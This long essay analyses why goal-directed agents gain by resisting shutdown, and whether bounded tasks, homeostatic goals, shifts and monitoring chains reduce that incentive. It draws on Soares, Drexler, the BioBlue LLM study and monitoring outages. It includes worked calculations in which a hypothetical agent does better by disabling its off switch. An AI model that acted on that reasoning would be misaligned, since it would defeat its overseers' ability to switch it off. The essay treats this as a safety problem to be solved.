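How much an agent gains by resisting shutdown depends on how long its goal lasts. Suppose an agent guards a storeroom that thieves will empty as soon as the agent is off, and each month there is a 1% chance that its operators switch it off. The agent could disable its off switch, but there is a 5% chance that the operators would notice and shut it down at once. If the goal lasts one month, leaving the switch alone gives a 99% chance of success and disabling it gives 95%, so the agent leaves it alone. Over ten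 years, leaving it alone gives only a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30), while disabling it still gives 95%. Disabling the switch gives the better chance once the goal lasts longer than about five months. If the goal has no end, the chance of success without tampering falls towards zero.

An end date weakens the incentive, which is one reason to replace a standing goal with a series of bounded services, but it doesn't always remove it. Soares's main example is the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. This is an achievement goal, and the broom gets no extra points for extra water. But Soares's broom maximises its expected score, so if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become slightly surer, perhaps by fetching more water in case of a leak. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that has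 to make just 32 paperclips, which could go on checking them for ever if checking has no downside for it.

A BDI program drops an achievement goal once it believes the goal has succeeded. An agent that maximises the probability of success never drops the goal, so in practice its achievement goal becomes a standing one.

### Which premises the thermostat lacks

A simple thermostat compares a temperature reading with a target and switches a heater on or off. The room is more likely to stay warm if the thermostat keeps running, and nothing in the device outweighs that benefit. The thermostat is harmless because it makes no predictions, has no representation of its plug, and can only switch the heater.

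Adding just one of these abilities changes little. Some heating systems use a weather forecast to plan ahead, heating a water tank before a cold night. This gathers reserves, but it stops when the tank is hot because the system controls nothing else. Its model includes temperatures and prices, but not people who might unplug it. An agent that followed fixed rules and controlled every lock in the building could do a lot of damage if the rules were bad, but it wouldn't search for ways to avoid being switched off.

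The danger therefore comes from combining planning, a wide range of actions and a model of the world that includes the agent's own shutdown. The specification matters mainly because it determines how much the agent can gain by using these capabilities. The achievement goal "fill the cauldron" is dangerous for a sufficiently capable maximiser, even though the maintenance goal "keep f true" is harmless for a thermostat.

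In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis with decision theory. He finds that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rational choice is biased towards options that leave less to chance, and towards keeping those desires. This supports the worry about the broom, but it is much weaker than the claim that almost every capable agent will resist shutdown. Bostrom also qualifies the thesis, noting that agents without easy ways to get resources may not find the effort worthwhile.

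Designers could also attack the argument's last premise by giving the agent a reason to accept shutdown, but Soares explains why this is hard. If the agent scores points for suspending itself when someone presses a button, it has an incentive to control whether anyone presses it. A designer can adjust the scores so that the agent expects the same total either way, but the agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would accept a software update that deleted the button as unused code. Soares wanted a system that can be switched, has no incentive to influence the switching, and has an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017, he knew of no method that achieved all three.

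### How a regulator holds a condition

In engineering, a regulator is a device that keeps some quantity near a target. Most regulators use negative feedback, measuring the gap between the target and the current value (the error) and acting to reduce it. This is reactive maintenance, but a regulator can respond to an error long before it becomes a failure.

Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5°C outside, the house needs 3 kilowatts to stay at a target of 20°C. A proportional controller sets the heater's output in proportion to how far the temperature is below the target, say 1 kilowatt per degree. The house then settles at 17.5°C, where the heater supplies 2.5 kilowatts and the house loses 2.5. It can't reach 20°C, because the heater would be off at that temperature. Raising the output per degree narrows the gap but doesn't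 close it, and can make the temperature swing up and down if the heater is slow to take effect.

Integral control closes the gap. The controller adds up the error over time and sets the output in proportion to the total:

output = K × (sum of all errors so far)

While the house is too cold, the total grows and so does the output. The output stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the total is large enough to keep the heater at 3 kilowatts. If the temperature outside falls to 0°C, the total grows again until the output reaches 4 kilowatts. The controller doesn't need to measure the temperature outside or have any information about why the house got colder.

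This gives simple feedback an advantage over a list of known problems. An open window, a missing roof tile and a cold night all register as a falling temperature, and the same response works for all of them if the heater is powerful enough.

### The homeostat and requisite variety

A thermostat's rule for responding is fixed, but in the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could change its own. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. Each magnet's position affected the currents in all four units, so moving one disturbed the rest. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to a new electrical setting, which Ashby had picked at random. The switch kept moving until all the magnets settled near the centre. With 25 settings per unit, the machine had 390,625 combinations.

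When Ashby reversed one of the connections, turning a correcting influence into a destabilising one, the machine searched until it found a combination of settings that worked with the new wiring. It needed no plan or model of its wiring, only a test for failure, a large stock of settings and time to try them. The need for time is a serious limitation because the magnets are out of range during the search. That is acceptable for a condition the agent can restore, but not for keeping a secret, which can't be restored once it is revealed.

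Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), sets a limit on what any regulator can do. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and a regulator has 3 responses. Suppose also that if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. By simple counting, it must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, which leads to at least four different outcomes. In general:

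number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

To hold the outcome to a single value, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. This assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, which isn't always true. Thick walls, for example, absorb many small changes in the weather, so a house that has them needs fewer responses from its heater.

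### What the two model theorems prove

Two theorems can seem to imply that good regulation requires a detailed model of the world. If it did, the thermostat's harmlessness would be a sign that it regulates poorly, and any regulator good enough to be useful would meet one of the premises of the safety argument.

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ashby study outcomes that depend on the state of a system and a regulator's response. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. The word "model" in the theorem means only this function from the system's states to the regulator's responses.

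The title is therefore easy to overstate. A rule that says "heater on below 20°C, otherwise off" is a function of the temperature, but it can't predict tomorrow's temperature or represent the house in any richer sense. In a cellar that stays at 12°C without help, the rule "do nothing" is also a function of the state, so an object that does nothing would qualify as a model of the cellar. The measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that always holds a bedroom at 40°C makes the outcome perfectly predictable and so counts as a good one.

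The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, is more substantial. It states that if a regulator has to bring the error to zero despite some kind of outside disturbance, and keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain something that can generate disturbances of the same kind.

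Integral control is the simplest case. The running total of the error stays constant when the error is zero, so it can match a constant heat loss, but it can't fully match a steadily growing one. If the air outside the example house cools by one degree per hour, the heater's output has to rise by 0.2 kilowatts per hour. The total only grows while there is an error, so the house stays slightly too cold while the cooling continues. A second running total, which adds up the first, removes this error. For a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, the regulator needs a component that can oscillate with the same period.

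The principle requires a model only of how the disturbances change over time. A controller can satisfy it without representing its owners or its off switch. Neither theorem shows that a good regulator must have the broad model of the world that the safety argument relies on.

### Adversaries and unforeseen faults

Regulators of this kind handle non-adversarial disturbances well within their range but fail in predictable ways beyond it. Suppose the example house has a 5-kilowatt heater and someone leaves a window open, doubling the rate of heat loss. At 5°C outside, the house now needs 6 kilowatts to stay at its target temperature, so it settles at 17.5°C while the integral controller's total keeps growing. When someone closes the window, the heater stays at full power until a period of overheating has brought the total back down. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by freezing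 the total while the heater is at its limit. If the heater breaks down, neither controller can do anything, because each acts only through the heater.

An adversary can also exploit a regulator through its sensor, because the regulator controls the sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature. Someone who warms the sensor by 5°C can make an integral controller hold the house at 15°C while the reading stays at 20°C, and a better controller will hold that wrong temperature more reliably.

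The homeostat can adapt to changes that nobody foresaw, but an adversary can interrupt its search. If one setting in 100 is stable and the machine tries 20 per minute, it takes five minutes on average to find a stable one. If an adversary rewires it every minute, the search restarts each time, and the machine has only an 18% chance of finding a stable setting before the next change.

Requisite variety makes this worse in security, because an attacker can look for a disturbance that the defender has no response to. To protect a network, an agent needs many possible responses, a way to check whether it can trust its sensors, and an ability to predict what an intruder will do next. The safety argument depends on abilities close to these. Shutdown is also hard to leave out of the agent's model, because intruders try to switch off defences too. An operator who disables the monitoring and an intruder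 who uses the operator's stolen password may look the same to the agent. Simple regulators avoid the danger partly because their jobs are easier.

### Goals that can be satisfied

One proposal is to give capable agents goals that, like hunger, can be satisfied. Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a range, because both too much and too little are harmful. Biologists call this homeostasis. An agent with a homeostatic objective would lose reward for overshooting its target as well as for falling short.

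Roland Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built small simulated worlds to test agents on homeostatic objectives. In his post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he traces the idea to his own writing from 2017. He wants an agent to balance several objectives, for example by minimising the squares of its deviations from each target. If one level is four units off and another is one unit off, moving the first a unit closer reduces its square from 16 to 9, while correcting the second reduces its square only from 1 to 0. The agent therefore works on whichever level is furthest from its target, and gains little by perfecting one that is already close.

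*Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes using such objectives in both reinforcement learning and language model fine-tuning. Objectives without a natural target, such as acquiring resources, would have diminishing returns. The agenda warns that an agent with an unbounded reward may resist people's attempts to correct it when their needs change.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether language models could pursue such objectives when a prompt explained them. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each went through four text-only simulations ten times, for 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the full history, with a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

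| Simulation | What the model chose | What good play looked like |
|---|---|---|
| One homeostatic level | How much to add to a level that also changed at random by −5 to +3 per step | Adding about one unit per step on average |
| Two homeostatic levels | How much to add to each of two independent levels | The same for both levels |
| Renewable resource | How much to harvest from a stock of at most 20, which regrew faster when it was larger | Leaving about 14 units, for a harvest of between five and six per step |
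| Two growing totals | How to divide up to 10 units per step between them | Keeping the totals balanced |

The rewards clearly favored good play. In the homeostatic simulations, the model gained 1 point for each unit it added, but lost 110 points per step if a level was 11 units above its target. The two totals started at 110 and 120, so a model that put all its units into the first would end with 1,110 and 120. Ten more units would then be worth about 0.9 points in the first total but 8 in the second, and the penalty for imbalance would be 494 points per step.

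In some trials, the models played well for all 100 steps. In many others, they played sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong in consistent ways. Some pushed a level or a total far past the useful amount, sometimes by increasing amounts. Others neglected one objective or repeated a pattern of actions that no longer suited the situation. In the resource simulation, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum but then harvested too little. With a single level, the models could add nothing when that was best, but with two levels they often couldn't, even though the levels were independent.

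The models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, were far from full. The abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copied patterns from their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, but it does not explain why this happened only when they had several objectives.

These results are weak evidence about current systems, because both models were small, date from 2024 and have much stronger successors. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also identified the patterns by reading the logs, not with an automated test. Their abstract describes the failures as emerging "reliably", while *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for further research on them, says models "occasionally" flip into this behaviour. The experiment still shows that a clear description of a satiable goal doesn't guarantee satiable behaviour over a long run. It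 doesn't test the proposal to train models on such rewards, since the models only read the rewards and weren't trained on them.

A satiable goal may also fail to prevent the behaviour that worried Omohundro and Bostrom. A homeostatic goal is still a maintenance goal, so the agent has to keep correcting the level for as long as it drifts. Suppose the storeroom guard has to keep the temperature within a range instead of keeping thieves out, and the temperature leaves that range whenever the agent is off. The agent has the same reason as before to avoid being switched off. The range limits how much heat it seeks, but not how certain it tries to be that the temperature will stay within the range. Other objectives could outweigh that reason, including one for staying under human control, but the designer would have to add them and give them enough weight.

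A commenter on Pihlakas's post raised the related objection that an agent with enough paperclips might turn to lunch, as the proposal intends, but only after building a second agent to guard the paperclips with an impenetrable fortress. The first agent's satisfaction wouldn't restrain the second. Pihlakas replied that this could well happen, and that he regards homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent.

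## Whether maintenance can be recast as repeated achievements

The storeroom guard had little reason to disable its off switch when its job lasted only a month. A designer could therefore avoid giving agents long-lasting goals and pursue each lasting aim through a series of short jobs. The engineer Eric Drexler has developed a proposal of this kind at length.

### Drexler's proposal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future in which highly capable AI consists of many services instead of one agent with open-ended goals. Each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. In his main example, a translation system has no goal beyond the text it is working on, however intelligent it is, and would only waste resources by gathering computers or protecting itself. He concludes that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite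 scope and duration, which designers can mostly do without.

Drexler writes that "essentially all practical tasks are (or can be) directly and naturally bounded". His examples include upkeep, such as monitoring a service's quality, supplying its resources and upgrading the systems that provide it.

The claim is harder to apply to security. Drexler sketches how a world with very capable AI could protect itself against hostile agents. Simulated attackers and defenders would compete to find the best defences, and people would then deploy those defences in advance. Both tasks have an end, but he also wants "ongoing" surveillance and security measures, which he doesn't divide into tasks. In a later comment, he recommends using AI for time- and resource-bounded work on engineering design, strategic planning and attack-and-defence testing, to help build the physical basis for a defensively stable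 world. Keeping that world stable would still be a maintenance goal.

One day of surveillance is bounded too, but that doesn't determine how the days have to fit together for the defence to hold throughout.

### Three ways to divide a maintenance goal

Suppose an operator wants to keep an online shop running, so f is "the shop is online". There are at least three ways to turn this into a series of bounded tasks:

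- **Shifts.** An agent keeps f true until a set time, when another agent takes over.
- **Scheduled checks.** A task starts at regular intervals, tests f, repairs the shop if f is false, and ends.
- **Triggered repairs.** An alarm starts a repair task when f fails, much as the Jason pattern does.

Suppose also that a repair takes ten minutes.

| Method | What starts a task | Longest outage if every task succeeds |
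|---|---|---|
| Shifts | A clock, every eight hours | None |
| Scheduled checks | A clock, every hour | About 70 minutes |
| Triggered repairs | An alarm, one minute after a failure | About 11 minutes |

Only shifts can preserve □f, because f always holds if the shifts cover every moment and f holds throughout each one. The other two methods act after f has failed, so at best they can restore it within a deadline. That may be enough for running a shop, but not for keeping a secret, since a secret can't be restored once it is revealed.

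The rover that checked its battery every five moves never ran flat because each check tested whether the charge would last until the next one, whatever the rover did in between. Each interval was therefore a shift, with all the work of keeping f true done at the start, so the rover isn't a counterexample, though it may look like one. An alarm that goes off early enough can work in the same way. In both cases, the designer has to know how fast things can go wrong.

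Drexler suggests something similar for security. He wants surveillance to establish reliable upper limits on what potential attackers could physically do. If an attacker can't assemble the means for an attack between two inspections, inspections can prevent attacks as well as detect them.

The goal for a shift is still a maintenance goal, but it has an end, like an order to keep a door shut until noon. Hübner and colleagues note that programmers often think in terms of goals such as "maintain P until Q becomes true". Having an end makes the goal easier to judge and weakens the incentive to resist shutdown. But during its eight hours the agent has to be as watchful as one with an endless goal, because an intruder who needs ten minutes can succeed within a single shift.

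Shorter shifts don't avoid this. If each shift lasts only one step, its goal concerns a single state, so it is finally an achievement goal. But then something has to start a new task at every step. An agent with only one step to act can also do little about problems that needed earlier preparation, so its success depends almost entirely on the state it inherits.

### What a series of shifts needs

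The argument that shifts can replace an endless goal works like a proof by induction. The designer chooses a condition, and a state that meets it is "fit for handover". If the first shift starts in such a state, and every shift that starts in one keeps f true and ends in one, then every shift succeeds and f always holds.

For this to work in practice and to be safer than a single standing agent, four premises have to be true:

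1. The shifts leave no gap between them.
2. Someone can judge at the end of each shift whether it succeeded.
3. Each shift leaves a state from which the next one can succeed.
4. Whatever starts the shifts is not itself an agent with a standing goal.

Without the last premise, the series might still keep f true, but the standing agent would be back.

### Gaps between shifts

Suppose there are three shifts a day, and each new agent needs five minutes to start after the previous one stops. The shop then has no agent for 15 minutes a day. If the shop were down for all of that time, that alone would break a 99% uptime target, which allows 14.4 minutes of downtime a day. If the task is to keep a secret, one gap might be enough for it to leak, especially if an attacker knows when the gap occurs.

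The usual way to avoid a gap between shifts is to overlap them, so that the outgoing agent continues until its successor is ready. But the successor may never become ready, so the designer must either end each shift at a fixed time and risk a gap, or let it run until relief arrives and risk it never ending.

A compromise is to allow a limited overrun, after which the agent puts the system into a safe state and stops. This works well for a storeroom, because the agent can lock the door and leave, but badly for the shop, whose only safe state is being online.

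### Judging a shift when it ends

If f is visible, a complete log of the shift settles whether f held throughout, which a single test at the end can't do.

Other versions of the goal are harder to divide into shifts. Suppose no outage may last longer than two hours, and one begins an hour before the end of a shift and continues for 90 minutes into the next. It lasts two and a half hours, but each shift contains less than two hours of it, so both pass if the operator judges them separately. The outgoing agent has to hand over the time the outage began, and the operator has to judge the second shift on the whole outage. A target for the share of time online doesn't have this problem, because if every shift meets it, so does the whole series.

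The premise fails outright if nobody can see the violation, as with the stolen backup disk, because every shift passes. The operator can then only judge whether the agent did its work, such as whether it reviewed every alert. That is a perform goal, and an agent can achieve it while f is false.

A shift of guarding a secret differs importantly from Drexler's translation example because it produces no comparable output to judge. Nearly everything that matters about a translation is in the text the system returns, so a reader who knows both languages can judge it straight away.

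### The spare part

The third premise can fail even if everyone can see whether f holds. Suppose f is "the pump is running", the pump's bearing lasts ten shifts, and a replacement takes two shifts to arrive. For simplicity, assume that orders go out only at the start of a shift and that fitting the bearing takes no time.

A new bearing goes in at the start of shift 1 and wears out at the end of shift 10. The pump needs a replacement by the start of shift 11, so someone has to order it by the start of shift 9. If nobody does, this happens:

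| Shift | Bearing life left at the end | Did the pump run throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 shifts | Yes |
| 9 | 1 shift | Yes |
| 10 | None | Yes |
| 11 | None | No |

If the operator judges each agent only on its own eight hours, the agents on shifts 9 and 10 both succeed, although by shift 10 an order would come too late to prevent an interruption. The agent on shift 11 fails, and it could have done nothing to prevent this.

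The pump may then stay broken. An order placed at the start of shift 11 arrives at the start of shift 13, too late to help the agent that places it, and the same is true of every later shift. So no agent in the series has a reason to order a bearing, and if the price comes out of its budget, each has a reason not to.

This follows from the feature that is supposed to make bounded tasks safe. Drexler points out that under bounded objectives, "remote and long-term effects will contribute no value", and he recommends charging systems for the resources they use. In his account, this discourages an agent from making harmful long-range plans. The same incentives also discourage the agent from ordering the bearing. A more capable optimiser won't fix this, because it will be even more reliable at leaving out work that doesn't count toward its objective.

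The solution is to add an end-state condition, which specifies what must be true when a task ends so that the next can succeed. Here, a shift succeeds only if the pump ran throughout and, at the end, the bearing has at least two shifts of life left or a replacement is on order. The agent on shift 8 can meet this condition without doing anything. By the end of shift 9, the bearing would have only one shift of life left, so the agent on that shift has to order a replacement at the start. The new bearing arrives just as the old one wears out, and the cycle repeats.

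Each shift's goal should require that a replacement bearing be due before the old one wears out, not just that one be on order. If agents could order at any time, the agent on shift 9 could order in its last minute, and the bearing would arrive at the end of shift 11. A replacement would be on order at the end of shift 9, but the pump would still stop.

The numbers also need to be chosen carefully. Suppose one delivery in ten takes three shifts instead of two. A year has 1,095 eight-hour shifts, so the pump needs about 110 bearings a year, and about eleven would arrive a shift late. Requiring three shifts of remaining life instead of two would prevent the resulting interruptions, but each bearing would have to be ordered a shift earlier.

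### The same problem in control engineering

This problem arises in model predictive control, where a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. Because each plan covers a limited period, the controller can follow a series of acceptable plans into a state from which no acceptable plan exists.

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a wall. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The controller plans one second ahead, and its only rule is not to hit the wall during that second:

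- At 50 metres, driving on at full speed is acceptable, because the car will still be 30 metres from the wall.
- At 30 metres, driving on is acceptable again, because it leaves 10 metres.
- At 10 metres, even full braking takes the car another 17.5 metres in the next second, so it hits the wall.

The car could have stopped if it had started braking at 50 metres. By 30 metres it was too late, although the rule had not yet been broken. The pump is in the same position at the end of shift 9.

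A controller has recursive feasibility if having an acceptable plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. The standard way to ensure this is to add a rule about where each plan ends. For the car, the rule could be that its stopping distance must not exceed its distance from the wall. At 50 metres, driving on for a second would break this rule, because the car would need 40 metres to stop and have only 30. Braking for a second would satisfy it, leaving the car 32.5 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 22.5 metres.

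The rule works because braking from any state that satisfies it leads to another state that satisfies it. Engineers call such a set of states control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, the controller has some action that keeps the system there. The controller can then always build its next plan by taking the rest of the old one and adding a step that stays in the set. The rover's rule, that its charge must be at least its distance from the depot, defines such a set.

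### Finding the end-state condition

If a designer has a complete model of the system, a computer can work out an end-state condition. It starts with every state in which f holds and repeatedly removes those from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until no more can be removed.

For the pump, the computer considers the states at the start of a shift and first rules out those in which the bearing has worn out and no replacement has arrived. It then removes states with one shift of life left and no replacement due by the next shift, because even an immediate order would take two shifts. It keeps states with two shifts of life left and nothing on order, since the agent can still order in time. The result is the condition above, correctly worded.

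The remaining states are exactly those from which some agent could keep f true forever. Such an agent never leaves this set, because if it did, f could fail later, so it also meets the end-state condition at the end of every shift. In principle, then, dividing the goal into shifts loses nothing, provided the model is right and each agent can see the state it inherits.

This is the best argument that the division can work. It replaces a promise about an endless run with a promise about one shift and the state at its end, both of which can be checked. The difficulty is building the model. A pump with one bearing has a few dozen states at most, but a real computer network has far too many to list, and nobody knows all the ways it can fail.

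### What starts the next task

A clock, which has no goals, can start shifts and scheduled checks. Similarly, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that current AI systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. That is reassuring for short tasks, but a role can be an ongoing job, such as responsibility for a network.

Suppose a program decides which tasks to start, and its operator rewards it for the shop's uptime over the year. The program then has a year-long maintenance goal, even if each task is short. If it can also predict its own shutdown and act on that prediction, the argument for self-preservation applies to it.

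Drexler recognises some of this risk, writing that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that agent-like behaviour arising from interactions between services needs more study. He expects systems of services to tend towards preserving themselves and acquiring resources, partly because useful services survive, but he distinguishes this from an agent's deliberate plan. His later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, repeats that such tendencies can emerge even if every task is bounded, and adds that LLMs can readily play the part of an agent with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt.

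### Whether the long horizon comes back

The main objection to end-state conditions is that they reintroduce the long horizon. For example, the agent on shift 9 orders a bearing that only later shifts will use. Each shift has to leave a state good enough for the next shift to do the same, and so on without end, so on this view the series of shifts still has a standing goal.

The reply is that the designer, not the agent, chose the condition. The agent on shift 9 has to check how much life the bearing has left and place an order. It doesn't need to predict what will happen next year or look for ways to influence it. The condition doesn't involve the off switch, so disabling the switch wouldn't help the agent meet it. Drexler describes a similar division of work between people and AI. Governments have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, even though it includes plans for an immediate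 response. People can do the long-range thinking slowly and leave only the fast part to a machine.

This reply works only if the condition is a specific list. Suppose the storeroom's owner hires a new guard every month and wants each to leave things in good order. If the condition is "the door is locked and the keys are in the safe", a guard can benefit from tampering with its off switch only during its own month, and that benefit isn't worth the risk. But if the owner scores each guard on the probability that the goods will still be there in ten years, disabling the switch gives the guard a much better chance of success. The guard then has the incentives of an agent with a ten-year goal, even though its job lasts a month.

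The calculated condition has the same flaw. If the model includes operators who may switch the agent off, and f fails whenever they do, the computer will remove every state in which the switch works. A designer who wants to keep the switch has to exclude shutdown from what the agent must guard against, and accept that f may fail if someone uses the switch. A cautious designer would therefore not use the condition that loses nothing.

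A specific list is safer, but it covers only what the designer thought of. Suppose the only supplier of bearings announces during shift 3 that it will close before shift 9. The agents on shifts 3 to 8 meet the end-state condition without placing an order, and the agent on shift 9 has nowhere to order from. An agent with a standing goal might have noticed the announcement and bought a year's supply.

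The designer can add "a supplier is still trading" to the list, but the list will still omit the next surprise. Replacing the list with "leave the pump in a state from which it can keep running" would cover surprises, but then the agent has to decide what the future requires, a decision the designer wanted to keep. A specific list may be good enough for years for a pump with known parts and reliable suppliers, but it is much less likely to be enough for a network with intruders looking for whatever the list leaves out.

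## Triggers and schedules as the place where vigilance goes

An operator who replaces a standing agent with scheduled checks or triggered repairs creates periods in which no task is running. If the online shop goes down during one of them, no task can notice, because the next one hasn't started. Either something else detects the failure and starts a task, or the shop stays down until the next check. The continuous part of the maintenance goal has therefore moved into the clock or the alarm. (Shifts without gaps keep the watching inside the tasks, since one agent is always on duty.)

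Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines, has this arrangement built in. One of its standard objects is the Job, a bounded task that runs a program until it finishes. *Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, describes the Job controller, an endless loop that gets each Job running and marks it as finished.

### Four parts of watching

A night guard can sense something (glass breaking), recognise a violation (a break-in), decide to act (by locking the vault) and have the authority to act (the key). A standing agent may also combine all four, but with bounded tasks the four can be split among different people and programs, depending on what launches the tasks.

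| What launches the task | Sensing | Recognising a violation | Deciding to act | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Nobody between ticks, then the task | The task | The designer decides when to check, the task whether to repair | The task, within preset permissions |
| Event rule | Sensors and logs, continuously | The rule, as the designer wrote it | The designer, in advance | The task, within preset permissions |
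| Human on call | Monitoring software | The software first, then the human | The human | The human, sometimes with a manager's approval |
| Supervising model | A feed of logs and readings | The model | The model | Whatever the operator grants, from paging someone to launching repairs |

A schedule suits the rover, whose battery drains at a known rate, better than it suits a network. With an event rule, the sensors run continuously, but the designer decided when writing the rule which conditions should trigger a response, perhaps years before they occur.

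A person on call is usually asleep or busy with something else, so software has to raise the alarm. Once alerted, the person can interpret a situation that nobody described beforehand, which a rule can't do.

A supervising model, which reads incoming data and starts tasks for other agents, can recognise an event and decide what to do as it happens. If it is also authorised to make repairs, it does everything the guard did, and the operator has in effect rebuilt the standing agent. If it can only page a person, the operator keeps control of the response but has to wait for that person to respond.

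### Missed events and repeated comparison

Suppose an operator wants ten copies of the shop's web server running. An event-driven controller starts one new copy each time it receives a message that a copy has died. If three copies die while the controller is restarting and one of the messages is lost, the controller starts only two copies, which leaves nine. Every later death triggers one replacement, so the number stays at nine. If a message arrives twice, the controller starts one copy too many and never removes it.

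A state-comparing controller instead counts the running copies on each pass, compares the count with the ten in the specification, and starts or stops copies to make up the difference. After the same accident, it counts seven and starts three, regardless of how many messages went missing or why the copies died. In the same way, a thermostat can respond to the cold from an open window without detecting that the window is open.

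Kubernetes controllers compare an object's actual state with its desired state. Kubebuilder's guide *What is a Controller* calls this design "level-based" and the event-driven one "edge-based", terms borrowed from hardware interrupts. The function that makes the comparison, Reconcile, receives only the object's name, with no information about what happened to it, so it has to read the actual state.

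Events are still useful because they speed up the response. When a copy dies, a message prompts the controller to run a pass immediately. If that message is lost and no other arrives, nothing prompts the pass, so a designer who wants a guarantee also needs a timer. With a pass every ten minutes, the fault lasts at most ten minutes plus the repair time, even if the message is lost.

A comparison can find only faults that still exist when it runs, so it misses an intruder who copies a customer's record and leaves. A designer can reduce this problem by having the database write every read to a permanent log and having each pass compare the whole log with the list of permitted reads. A missed message then delays discovery of the intrusion instead of preventing it.

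### Heartbeats and who watches the watcher

Silence from an alarm can mean that all is well or that the alarm has stopped working. A heartbeat shows which is true. For example, the monitoring program sends a short signal every minute, and a second program raises an alarm if three minutes pass without one.

A dead-man's switch applies the same idea to a person. A train driver has to keep a pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver releases it, so nobody needs to recognise that the driver has collapsed. Operators of computer systems often build an equivalent by writing a rule that always fires and sending its alerts to an outside service, which pages someone when the alerts stop. The train's switch can act by itself because a stationary train is usually safe, but a switch for the online shop can only alert someone.

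A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that it works. The museum robot's battery monitor could keep sending heartbeats while its gauge was stuck at 60%. A better test is to stage a harmless violation, such as an unauthorised read, and page someone if no alarm follows.

The program that receives the heartbeats can also stop. A third program could monitor it, and a fourth could monitor the third, but the last program in the chain will have nothing monitoring it. Ensuring that a monitor is always running is itself a maintenance goal, and adding another bounded task doesn't satisfy it.

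Operators end the chain of monitors by having two monitors watch each other or by having a person check the last one. Kubernetes can also run several copies of its control software, so that another takes over if one fails. This works well if the failures are independent. If each of two monitors is down 0.1% of the time, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. But a shared fault that stops both for an hour once a year adds 3,600 seconds, more than a hundred times as much. The second monitor therefore adds little protection unless it runs on different machines, and preferably on different software and a different network.

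### When the alarm fails with the system

Datadog sells monitoring, so many of its customers depend on its alarms to start their own repairs. On 8 March 2023, an outage hit all its products in five regions. Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, reports that customers' monitors were "unavailable and not alerting" from 06:03 UTC. Every event rule those customers had written on Datadog stopped at once.

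Datadog also uses its own product to monitor itself, and it lost most of that monitoring too. It had prepared for this with a few simple monitors that run entirely outside its infrastructure and use its service the way a customer would. de Vesine (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, gives a timeline in which sensing was the quick part:

- At 06:00, an automatic software upgrade triggered the outage.
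- At 06:03, monitoring detected a problem.
- At 06:08, two teams received pages. One assumed that the fault was local to its own product. The other, which had the pages from the outside monitors, soon worked out that the trouble was widespread.
- At 06:18, the second team opened a high-severity incident, which took longer than usual because the outage also affected the tool for opening incidents.
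- At 06:32, responders diagnosed a global outage.

Datadog needed three minutes to detect that something was wrong and about half an hour to recognise what it was. Its engineers had trouble believing the diagnosis because the regions shared no infrastructure, and the responders knew of nothing that could change all the regions at once. The unattended upgrade, a small maintenance task that ran without anyone watching, could do so.

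Many of the engineers who helped had not been paged, but noticed the activity in a shared chat channel outside their working hours and joined in. More than 50 people were working on the problem within the first hour, so Datadog relied that night partly on vigilance that did not come from any trigger.

PagerDuty, which companies use to page their staff, failed in a different way. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) describes how a programming error in a new feature made the company's message queue, Kafka, keep track of millions of unnecessary connections until it ran out of memory. For 38 minutes at the peak, PagerDuty rejected about 95% of the events that customers' systems sent through its main interface. A rejected event couldn't page anyone unless the customer's system sent it again.

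PagerDuty's own alarms went off, but 18 of the 19 urgent pages were about webhooks, the automatic messages PagerDuty sends to other software, and these pages obscured the signals about the core fault. The public status page was out of date for the first two hours because its automation had failed. Once the system looked stable, the team behind the new feature, unaware that the feature had caused the trouble, extended it from 25% to 75% of traffic, and the queue failed again that afternoon.

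Shared dependencies can be hard to spot from outside. Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, acknowledges that some customers ran their monitoring on Google's cloud and so received no signal of the outage. Grafana (2025), a monitoring company, warned on its status page that the outage might affect its alerting even for customers whose installations ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Customers who had chosen another cloud to avoid this problem could therefore still have depended on Google for their alerts.

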